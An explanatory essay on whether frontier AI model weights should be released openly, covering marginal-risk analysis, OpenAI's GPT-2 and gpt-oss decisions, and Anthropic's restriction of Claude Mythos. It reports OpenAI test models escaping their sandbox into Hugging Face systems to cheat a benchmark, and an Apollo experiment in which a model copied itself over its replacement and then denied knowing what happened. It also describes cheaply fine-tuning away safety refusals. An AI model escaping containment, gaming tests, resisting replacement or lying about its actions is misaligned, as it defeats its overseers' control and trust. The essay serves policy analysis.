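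The argument for closure depends on somebody deciding which models are too dangerous to release openly, so a poor guide to danger is a serious problem. Critics can accept that dangerous abilities exist and still doubt that anyone can draw the line in the right place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concedes that abilities develop unpredictably and that evaluators have to forecast the harm before an irreversible release. Seger and colleagues note that people have sometimes discovered a model's abilities only after it was in use. They also cite researchers who showed that ordinary drug-discovery software could help design chemical weapons. Such software is far narrower than a chatbot, so a rule based on size or general ability would miss it.

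Supporters of keeping the most powerful models closed propose testing each model before release, including versions that the testers have fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible, and waiting when the results are unclear. They argue that a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one. This is a good reason for caution when a model may be too dangerous to release. Applied to every uncertainty, though, it would justify withholding almost any model, and hospitals and researchers lose the benefits of a useful model while it is withheld.

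Bengio is more concerned with who decides which models stay closed. He asks whether company executives or elected governments should make that choice, and says the answer should be obvious to anyone who believes in democracy. The Centre for Future Generations points out that developers currently decide for themselves, without shared standards.

### Amodei's post of July 2026

On 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter supporting open weights, Anthropic published a reply by Amodei. Some people had accused the company of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. Amodei denied this and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

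Of the two fears Amodei described, the greater is that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. Open release has no bearing on this fear. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security service.

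His lesser fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have "serious alignment problems", meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He does think open weights may increase these risks, because safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. But he sees no point in stopping American businesses from using open-weight models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

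He asks for limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Testers would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He thinks the tests should show whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger, and he mentions new training methods that might make open models safer. He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but rejects its claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers.

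Masnick (2026) was unconvinced in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, whose headline goes on to say that the company just wants to ban everything that makes such models good. He is partly right, because the same test can affect open and closed models differently. A model that can give useful help with a biological weapon might pass as a hosted service, because the developer's filters block those answers, but fail as a download, because users can delete the filters. If failing a test prevented release, the rule would in practice stop some open models and allow closed ones of the same ability. But that is what the argument for withholding recommends, and it is much narrower than a ban on all open-weight models.

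Anthropic also earns its money from closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that a company's business helps predict its position, and that chipmakers such as Nvidia gain from every additional model. Amodei says his goal has never been protection from competition. Readers may discount his testimony because of Anthropic's financial interest, as they may discount Nvidia's. But Bengio and Hinton made the same argument without having a hosted model to sell.

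### Rivals who publish anyway

One developer's restraint achieves little if another soon publishes a model with the same abilities. For this reason, someone can accept every claim about recall, safeguards, monitoring and harm and still doubt that they justify keeping a model closed. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point when they ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and it also underlies the idea of marginal risk.

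Defenders of withholding models reply that delay is useful. Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of companies first so that they could start repairing their software before attackers had a similar tool. How much the delay helps depends on how long it lasts and how much repair work gets done. In Nolan's article, Bengio estimated that Chinese models were about six months behind American ones and said the gap did little to reduce the underlying risk.

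Bengio therefore wants an international agreement that includes China. In a remark quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*, he describes somebody in one country using a dangerous model developed in another to attack a third. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly describes the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest. Anthropic accepts in its post that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because China would also be a victim.

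Bengio himself has said that governments would find it hard to trust one another to keep a treaty, because AI is mostly software, which people can easily change and hide. Until there is an agreement, the objection is strong for any ability that a rival is about to publish, but weak for one that only a single developer has.

### Models that behave dangerously by themselves

The risks described so far involve a human attacker, but a model could also do harmful things that nobody asked for. The developer can shut down such a model if it runs only on the developer's computers. Once the weights are public, people who have not heard of the fault, or do not believe in it, will keep running their copies.

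In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test broke out of their sealed environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face's production systems in an attempt to cheat on a benchmark, Axios reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the model, according to a reporter's notes reproduced in Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. A developer cannot do this once it has published a model's weights. Amodei evidently had the incident in mind, since the words "serious alignment problems" in his post link to an article about the attack. *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (Davison, 2026) reprints the post with its links.

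The same incident shows the limits of keeping a model closed, because the developer that lost control was a closed one. It could deactivate the model afterwards only because it still held every copy. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父辛顿：今明年AI领域有可能发生切尔诺贝利等级的事故* (2026), Hinton compared the break-in to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He fears an AI counterpart to Chernobyl within a year or so, in which human hackers might use AI to cause a long power cut or paralyse the financial system for a week. He wants mandatory safety tests and independent evaluation of frontier models.

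Bengio supports the misalignment argument with laboratory results. In one experiment by the testing group Apollo, a model found files indicating that a new version would replace it. Its written reasoning included a plan to avoid this, and it ran a command to copy itself over the new version. When the experimenter asked what had happened, it replied that it did not know. These were controlled tests, and no model escaped. Bengio also worries that somebody who wants humanity to disappear could instruct a powerful open model to pursue that goal, even if nothing had gone wrong in its training.

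Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes two objections. The first is that nobody yet knows how to align AI, including closed developers. The second is that if closed developers did solve alignment, their lead of about six months would give them time to warn everyone and prepare before an open model became equally dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, similarly expects that by the time an open model could help terrorists build a biological weapon, much stronger closed systems would probably find and stop them.

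Kokotajlo disputes the premise about very large harm by arguing that better AI will contain it. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* replies that such protection would amount to worldwide surveillance of people who run open models, which no country could impose alone and few AI leaders would defend in public. Its author, who values open models and does not want to regulate them today, also doubts that closed models are far enough ahead. The gap that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro would leave 64 days to prepare such protection. Kokotajlo also assumes that the strongest closed systems will be safe, which the misalignment argument calls into question.

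### Faults that outsiders cannot see

Withholding weights also keeps them from researchers who might find a model's faults, so critics can accept all the premises of the case for closed models and still object that closure creates a safety risk of its own. Seger and colleagues agree that outside study is valuable, especially for complicated safety problems that no single test will reveal, but they deny that it requires publishing the weights. A developer could let auditors download a model under restrictions, open a special research API, pay people who report dangerous behaviour, or release the model in stages. Bengio suggests giving trustworthy researchers access to the code, with technical measures that stop them from taking a copy away.

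These arrangements would preserve much of the benefit if the researchers were independent. A company that picks its own examiners can avoid those likely to be critical, so Seger and colleagues want someone else to select them. They also expect that some developers will not adopt such standards voluntarily and that governments will have to enforce them.

Bengio reached the same view about Mythos. Anthropic alone had chosen who received the model, and the first companies were all American. He told Nolan that private individuals should not decide what happens to other people's infrastructure, and he asked about the companies and countries that had been left out. He wants a public regulator for advanced AI, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, to oversee such decisions.

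## The case for deciding model by model

Many people on both sides of the dispute, including Seger and Amodei, allow exceptions. Some researchers go further and argue that neither open nor closed release is right for every model. A speech-recognition model and a model that can plan a cyberattack raise very different problems. They say that before each release, a developer should ask how much harm it would add and what people would lose without it.

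The usual way to answer the first half of that question is to estimate marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for this. Most of the 25 researchers who wrote it worked at universities or research institutes. Others worked at Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla, which publish or promote open models, and none worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

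### Six steps, worked through one threat

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from computer security, where engineers list who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to protect. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to threats including fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst says who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Here the culprits are mostly individuals and online groups who make images of public figures or people they know.
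2. Describe the existing risk, leaving open models aside. People have made such images with Photoshop for years, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media companies can take the images down, and a non-profit coordinates removal across platforms. Little prevents someone from running the software at home.
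4. Estimate the added risk. People can fine-tune an open image generator to depict one particular person, then share the result with others who have no technical skill. A closed developer can block such requests, but users of an open model can easily get round the block. Several real cases had already caused clear harm.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Many image generators run on a laptop or phone, so withdrawing them is not feasible. Platforms and police can pursue the versions built for this purpose, and the images themselves, though encrypted channels make that harder.
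6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the old ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case, so the method does not always favour openness. They reached the opposite conclusion about software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools in 2024 and defenders could use the new models too. But under the sixth step they stated their assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The flaws that Claude Mythos has since found are reason enough to redo that analysis.

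The first step usually gets too little care. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave the imagined attacker vague, and proposes describing each one by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. A developer can learn little about what a funded group could do in a year from testing novices for an afternoon.

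The result of the fourth step can depend on whether an analyst compares the open model with closed models or with older technology such as web search. An open model may add little to what a poorly protected closed model already allows, but a great deal to what web search allows.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only risks that somebody has thought of. It also offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, so a decision to publish can't be based on it alone.

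### An experiment without a comparison group

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against their six steps and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but that it does not show by itself that open models add risk. One of the six, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), contained an experiment but neither an account of the existing risk nor evidence of the added risk.

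Gopal and colleagues asked 17 people in the Boston area to pose as terrorists and find out how to obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic. They were to ask two versions of Meta's Llama 2 openly malicious questions. One version still had Meta's safeguards. Outside developers had trained the other to stop refusing, and the research team had trained it further on scientific papers. Participants could also search the web.

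The original model almost always refused, and the modified one nearly always tried to answer. After one to three hours, nobody had all the necessary information, though the team judged that one person had come very close. All but one participant found the modified model much more helpful. Removing the original model's refusals cost about $200, while training it had cost several million. The team concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would give many people the means to obtain pandemic viruses, however good the safeguards were at release.

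The experiment is good evidence that people can remove safeguards cheaply, but poor evidence of marginal risk. Participants had the models as well as the web, and nobody tried the task with web search alone, so the results cannot show how much the modified model contributed. The modified model also invented references, which wasted participants' time, and a group using only a search engine might have done as well.

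A better experiment would assign people at random to three groups: web search only, web search with the original model, and web search with the modified one. Comparing the search-only group with the modified-model group would show what the modified model adds to existing technology. Comparing the two model groups would show how much difference the safeguards make. The experiment would also need far more than 17 people, since small groups can reveal only very large differences.

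Gopal and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that even if the information is available elsewhere, a model helps people judge quickly whether a plan is feasible, and that this ease affects what people do. That is plausible, because some would-be attackers probably give up when a task looks too hard. But researchers can also measure ease, by recording how far each group gets in the same time. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that did compare language models against internet access and found no significant increase in access to the necessary information. Those studies used models that are now old, so their results may not hold for current ones.

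### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI made a more careful comparison, although it compared models rather than people. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) noted that developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker would modify the model first. OpenAI therefore used its own training methods to try to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. It assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

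The team mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. The team also trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another for hacking, on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

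For comparison, the team used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" capability level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

The biology training worked fairly well. On four internal tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 on one, by one point, and scored lower on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit where several of Gopal's team had worked, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, often by a small margin.

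The hacking training achieved little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The team also tested models on simulated computer networks, where a model must link many steps into a complete attack. Every model scored zero unless it was given hints. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on promising ideas, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching published code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would risk discovery.

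Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models but did not substantially advance them, and that the marginal risk was small. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of rival open models, because the team did not give them the same harmful training. But the team's training data was limited and its tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. Judged by the method of Kapoor and colleagues, the study describes the attacker and the uncertainties well, but it barely examines society's defences or how easily they could improve.

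Outsiders had a limited part in the work. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, did not ask METR whether it should publish the model, and had to approve METR's account of the review. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for "High" biological capability in advance but did not disclose them, so outsiders cannot compare the model's scores with the level that would have counted as too dangerous. The study also left out the possibility of a company with more money heavily retraining gpt-oss for its own purposes and publishing the result, which would give attackers a better starting point.

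The Centre for Future Generations calls OpenAI's comparison with existing models "a moving target". It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

### How small additions compound

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many acceptable increases can produce an unacceptable total. If each release adds 5 per cent to the risk left by the one before, ten releases raise the risk by about 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

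| Release | Increase over the release before | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 4th | 5% | 22% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |
| 15th | 5% | 108% |

The 5 per cent figure is illustrative, but many researchers share the concern. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* compares the process to boiling a frog slowly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially, and considers the practice especially bad policy for open weights because developers cannot withdraw them. Wallace and colleagues agree that a series of releases could raise risk to a dangerous level without any clear jump, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

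Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This rule keeps risk from rising with each new system, but a marginal risk test does not if it lets every developer add a little. Published models also remain in use alongside their successors, whereas a new train often replaces an old one.

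The problem can also affect closed models. Microsoft's safety policy compares a new model's abilities with those of tools already available, including open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if developers also count models they expect rivals to release, each can justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will too.

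But risk does not have to compound. If better defences cut it by 5 per cent after each release, ten releases would leave it about 2 per cent below where it started. Some releases may also add almost no risk, because attackers already have an equally useful model. The objection is strongest where models' abilities keep growing and defences improve slowly, as Amodei fears will happen in biology.

### A fixed baseline and its costs

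One remedy is to measure every release against the same baseline, such as the world before language models. If the limit were 20 per cent above that baseline, the first three releases in the example would pass and the fourth would fail. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) favours comparison with people or with tools that do not use AI, because comparison with earlier AI models can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

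The first step is to estimate the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a possible attack into steps and estimates each one as if the attacker had no language model, using past frequencies, case studies, incident reports and expert review. This may work for common crimes such as online fraud. Biological attacks are so rare that experts have to rely largely on judgement, and there is no earlier equivalent of a model escaping human control. The baseline will also become harder to check as fewer people work without AI.

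Percentages can mislead even with a good baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. A useful limit would therefore refer to expected deaths or damage. Somebody would have to decide how much is tolerable, which is a political choice as much as a technical one.

The most serious drawback of a fixed baseline is its effect on the last developer to publish. In the example, the fourth developer must withhold its model although three similar ones are already public. This deprives users of the model's benefits but denies attackers only a little extra help. Developers can use a fixed baseline to tell when total risk has become too high, but the remedy may be better defences rather than withholding one more model. They still need to measure marginal risk as well, because it better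 indicates what withholding that model would achieve.

### Proposals between open and closed

Several proposals would keep some benefits of open release while reducing the danger. Seger and colleagues favour structured access for models that are too risky to publish, which would let researchers study them while the developer keeps the weights. A university without the hardware to run a large model might gain more from a good research service than from the weights.

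But under structured access, researchers would lose the freedom to work without permission. Closed developers regularly retire old models, which prevents others from repeating experiments, and their safeguards can block legitimate work, such as simulating how people use abusive language. Structured access for researchers also wouldn't help a hospital that wants to run its own model or a start-up that wants a cheaper one.

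Capability thresholds would let developers publish any model that stays below a specified level of danger. Many companies already have such thresholds in their safety policies, though a company whose model crosses one may strengthen its safeguards rather than withhold the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can use filters and monitoring to contain some of the danger. These rules would apply only to models near the frontier. Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes models, contributed to the proposal.

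The threshold could change as society's defences improve. A forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, argues that publishing models that could substantially help with biological attacks would currently cause many expected deaths. Better screening of DNA orders could reduce that number, and much stronger defences might eventually remove the danger. The post also weighs these deaths against the possible benefits of open release for safety research and public awareness.

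Supporters of thresholds give up open access to the most capable models and rely on tests that may not be good enough. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still sell access and monitor its customers, but the developer of a similar open-weight model would have had to choose between withholding it and releasing it despite the uncertainty.

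A third proposal is to release the weights after a delay. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a version in which a developer first offers the model through an API, watches for dangerous features and perhaps trains it further. The developer releases the weights only if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. Casper and colleagues also see staged deployment as a way to discover unexpected uses while the developer can still change its plans. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was an early example.

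Delaying the release of the weights preserves most of the benefits of openness, but users get an older model and cannot be sure the developer will ever release them. Customers of a hosted service also face filters and monitoring, so their behaviour during the trial period does not show what people will do once they can remove both. A developer would still need to run tests like those of Wallace and colleagues.

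Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, which combines several of these ideas. More capable models would have to meet stricter conditions, and developers would publish weights only if they had credible evidence that they could manage the risks. For the most sensitive uses, verified users might receive the weights for approved purposes, much as researchers apply for access to medical databases. Tiered release gives up anonymous access and needs common standards and somebody to enforce them. Even with verified users, the weights could still leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did.

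Gopal and colleagues would let developers decide whether to release a model, but would make anyone who publishes its weights, or fails to protect them from theft, liable for catastrophic harm that the model helps to cause. Developers would have to buy insurance, which would cost little or nothing for a model with no plausible route to catastrophe and more as the danger grows. Insurers would have to set prices without any past catastrophe of this kind to guide them, and perhaps only rich companies could afford to publish the most capable open models.

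## Decisions to withhold or restrict a model

Since at least 2019, developers have been deciding which models to hold back, mostly without agreed rules. OpenAI made the first well-known decision to hold one back, although it had begun with a promise of openness.

### OpenAI's promise and its retreat

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit research institution. They promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, including code, and to share any patents with the world (Fortune, 2015).

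Three weeks later one of them, Ilya Sutskever, explained in private why this would have to end. In an email reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, he responded to an essay about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves too fast for anyone to react. He wrote that publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe system, and that as AI got closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He still thought sharing everything was right "for recruitment purposes" in the short and possibly medium term, as quoted by VentureBeat.

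Elon Musk, another founder, answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued the company, so it had an interest in showing that he had agreed. But the emails were written eight years before the dispute, and they show that the retreat was less of a change of mind than it seemed. Recruits drawn by the promise in 2016 could not have known that Sutskever did not expect it to last.

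OpenAI also had a financial reason to change. By its own account, it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power, and by the end of that year its leaders wanted a for-profit company to raise the money. In 2018, a year before it had a model it was afraid to release, OpenAI published a charter in which it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published.

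### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, but it was far from reliable. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said that about half the attempts on familiar subjects came out reasonably well, that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that staff had picked the published samples by hand.

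OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing, so it published only the smallest version and withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It was not sure the decision was right and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. In May 2019, it adopted a staged release plan.

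| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI knew or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | fears of misuse, but no evidence yet |
| May | 355 million | many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The date of the last release comes from Synced (2019).)

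Between stages, four universities studied the larger versions under an agreement that barred commercial use. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would, so the result is weak evidence about unsupervised output. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. This showed that extremists could misuse the model, but it was not evidence that any had done so.

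OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of text from the full model, but OpenAI thought a system in real use would need accuracy of at least 99.9 per cent. A detector that mislabelled 5 per cent of genuine posts would wrongly flag 50,000 in every million.

OpenAI released the full model anyway, citing among its reasons a Cornell survey in which readers rated its output only slightly more credible than the previous version's. The three larger versions received credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The last increase was 0.19, but the total increase from the 355-million-parameter version, the smallest of the three, was 0.84. Comparing each release only with the last can hide a larger total increase, although the stakes here were low.

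OpenAI found little sign of misuse. It saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It conceded that it could not know of every threat. Nobody could monitor what people did with the downloaded versions, and the lack of observed misuse of the smaller ones was weak evidence about how people would use the largest.

The announcement annoyed many researchers. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, criticised the fanfare, while OpenAI's Jack Clark defended the announcement in MIT Technology Review. Others compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which had made fakery easier without ruining public life. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, rejected the comparison on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

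The replications weakened the case for secrecy, but some developers also limited the release of their own models, which is the best evidence that OpenAI influenced anyone. Etzioni's own institute built a similar model, Grover, with the University of Washington and initially withheld the large versions. Hugging Face decided against publishing a large GPT-2 model, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. In August OpenAI knew of no public release of a model of GPT-2's full size. By November other developers had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 could have achieved very little, and OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete example of staged release.

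In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi calls GPT-2 harmless in retrospect but says the concern was "highly reasonable" at the time. That seems fair, since OpenAI was wrong about the danger of this model but had said it was uncertain, and researchers waited only nine months. The experiment could not show whether staged release works, because one would expect no misuse whether the precaution succeeded or was unnecessary.

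### GPT-3 and the sale of access

With GPT-3, OpenAI gave up the idea of eventually releasing the weights to the public. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 the company began offering GPT-3 to selected customers through a hosted service.

OpenAI's announcement gave several reasons for offering the model as a hosted service. Customers' payments would fund its research. Few organisations could have run such a large model themselves, so a hosted service would reach more people than a download. OpenAI could also cut off customers who misused the service.

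The last of these reasons, safety, is sound. It supports keeping control of the model but does not require charging for access. OpenAI could have run a free service for vetted researchers if safety had been its only aim and somebody else had covered the cost. Safety also does not explain why OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3 that September. The commercial reason would have applied equally to a harmless model. Both reasons favoured a hosted service, so the decision does not show which mattered more to OpenAI.

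The service let OpenAI watch for abuse and widen access gradually, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list in late 2021. It did not keep the technology scarce for long. BigScience published BLOOM, a model about the same size as GPT-3, in 2022, and people can now download far more capable models for free. The business model of selling access through an API lasted, and it gave developers a financial reason to keep weights private whether or not a model was dangerous.

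### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI made both decisions case by case. Many developers have since adopted frontier safety policies, which set out in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. These policies became common after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhang describes them as if-then commitments, under which a developer must apply a safeguard it has already specified if tests show that a model has crossed a defined threshold. The developer might restrict access to verified users at a lower threshold and withhold the model from public release at a higher one. Nearly all the policies published by April 2026 had thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Whether companies will keep to them under commercial pressure is largely untested.

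Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a current example. A model crosses one of its thresholds if it speeds up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that the model's abilities had risen faster than the earlier trend. It attributed the rise to causes other than AI-accelerated research, so it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Applying the threshold meant deciding why the model had improved, and only people inside the company had the information to do that.

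Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos was the best-known of its kind in 2026, and it was as discretionary as the one in 2019. Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and the four kinds of risk it assessed under the policy did not include cyberattacks, the main reason for the restriction. Zhang makes the understandable mistake of citing Mythos as a model that stayed private because it crossed a high threshold.

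### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Anthropic feared that attackers would use the model to do the same if anyone could buy access. It also expected other developers, some of them less careful, to build similarly capable models before long.

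On 7 April it announced that it would not offer the model to the public. Access went to the members of a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch:

- the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia;
- the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks;
- the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

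More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free usage ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Safety and profit conflicted more here than they had with GPT-3, since Anthropic was declining to sell its best model to most of its customers. But describing a model as too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who suspected the claims were "overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. The software developer Simon Willison sided with Anthropic on the day of the announcement, in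 *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

Some outsiders were able to evaluate Mythos Preview. The British government's AI Security Institute gave it security puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025, and it succeeded 73 per cent of the time. The institute also had it attack a simulated company network in a 32-step test that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all the steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. But nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute's report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The tests could not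 establish whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in June for *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separated two abilities that an attacker needs and that Anthropic had praised together: finding a flaw and then developing an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. On an index built from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. These results support the claim of a large jump in exploitation.

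The evidence for the claim about finding flaws was weaker. Glasswing partners reported many more flaws that spring, but they were also spending far more on looking for them, so earlier models might have found the same ones. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, had already searched it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

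This split does not undermine the restriction, because the better-supported claim matters more for attackers. Public databases list flaws that many organisations have not repaired, and a model that turns these flaws into working attacks is dangerous even if it finds nothing new. Epoch AI expected wide access to force everyone to repair software much faster.

### The release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after the restriction, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how soon this came after the company had said that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic responded that it had built better safeguards.

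Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check requests, and when they detect one about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The user is told when this happens. At launch, this affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity restrictions lifted.

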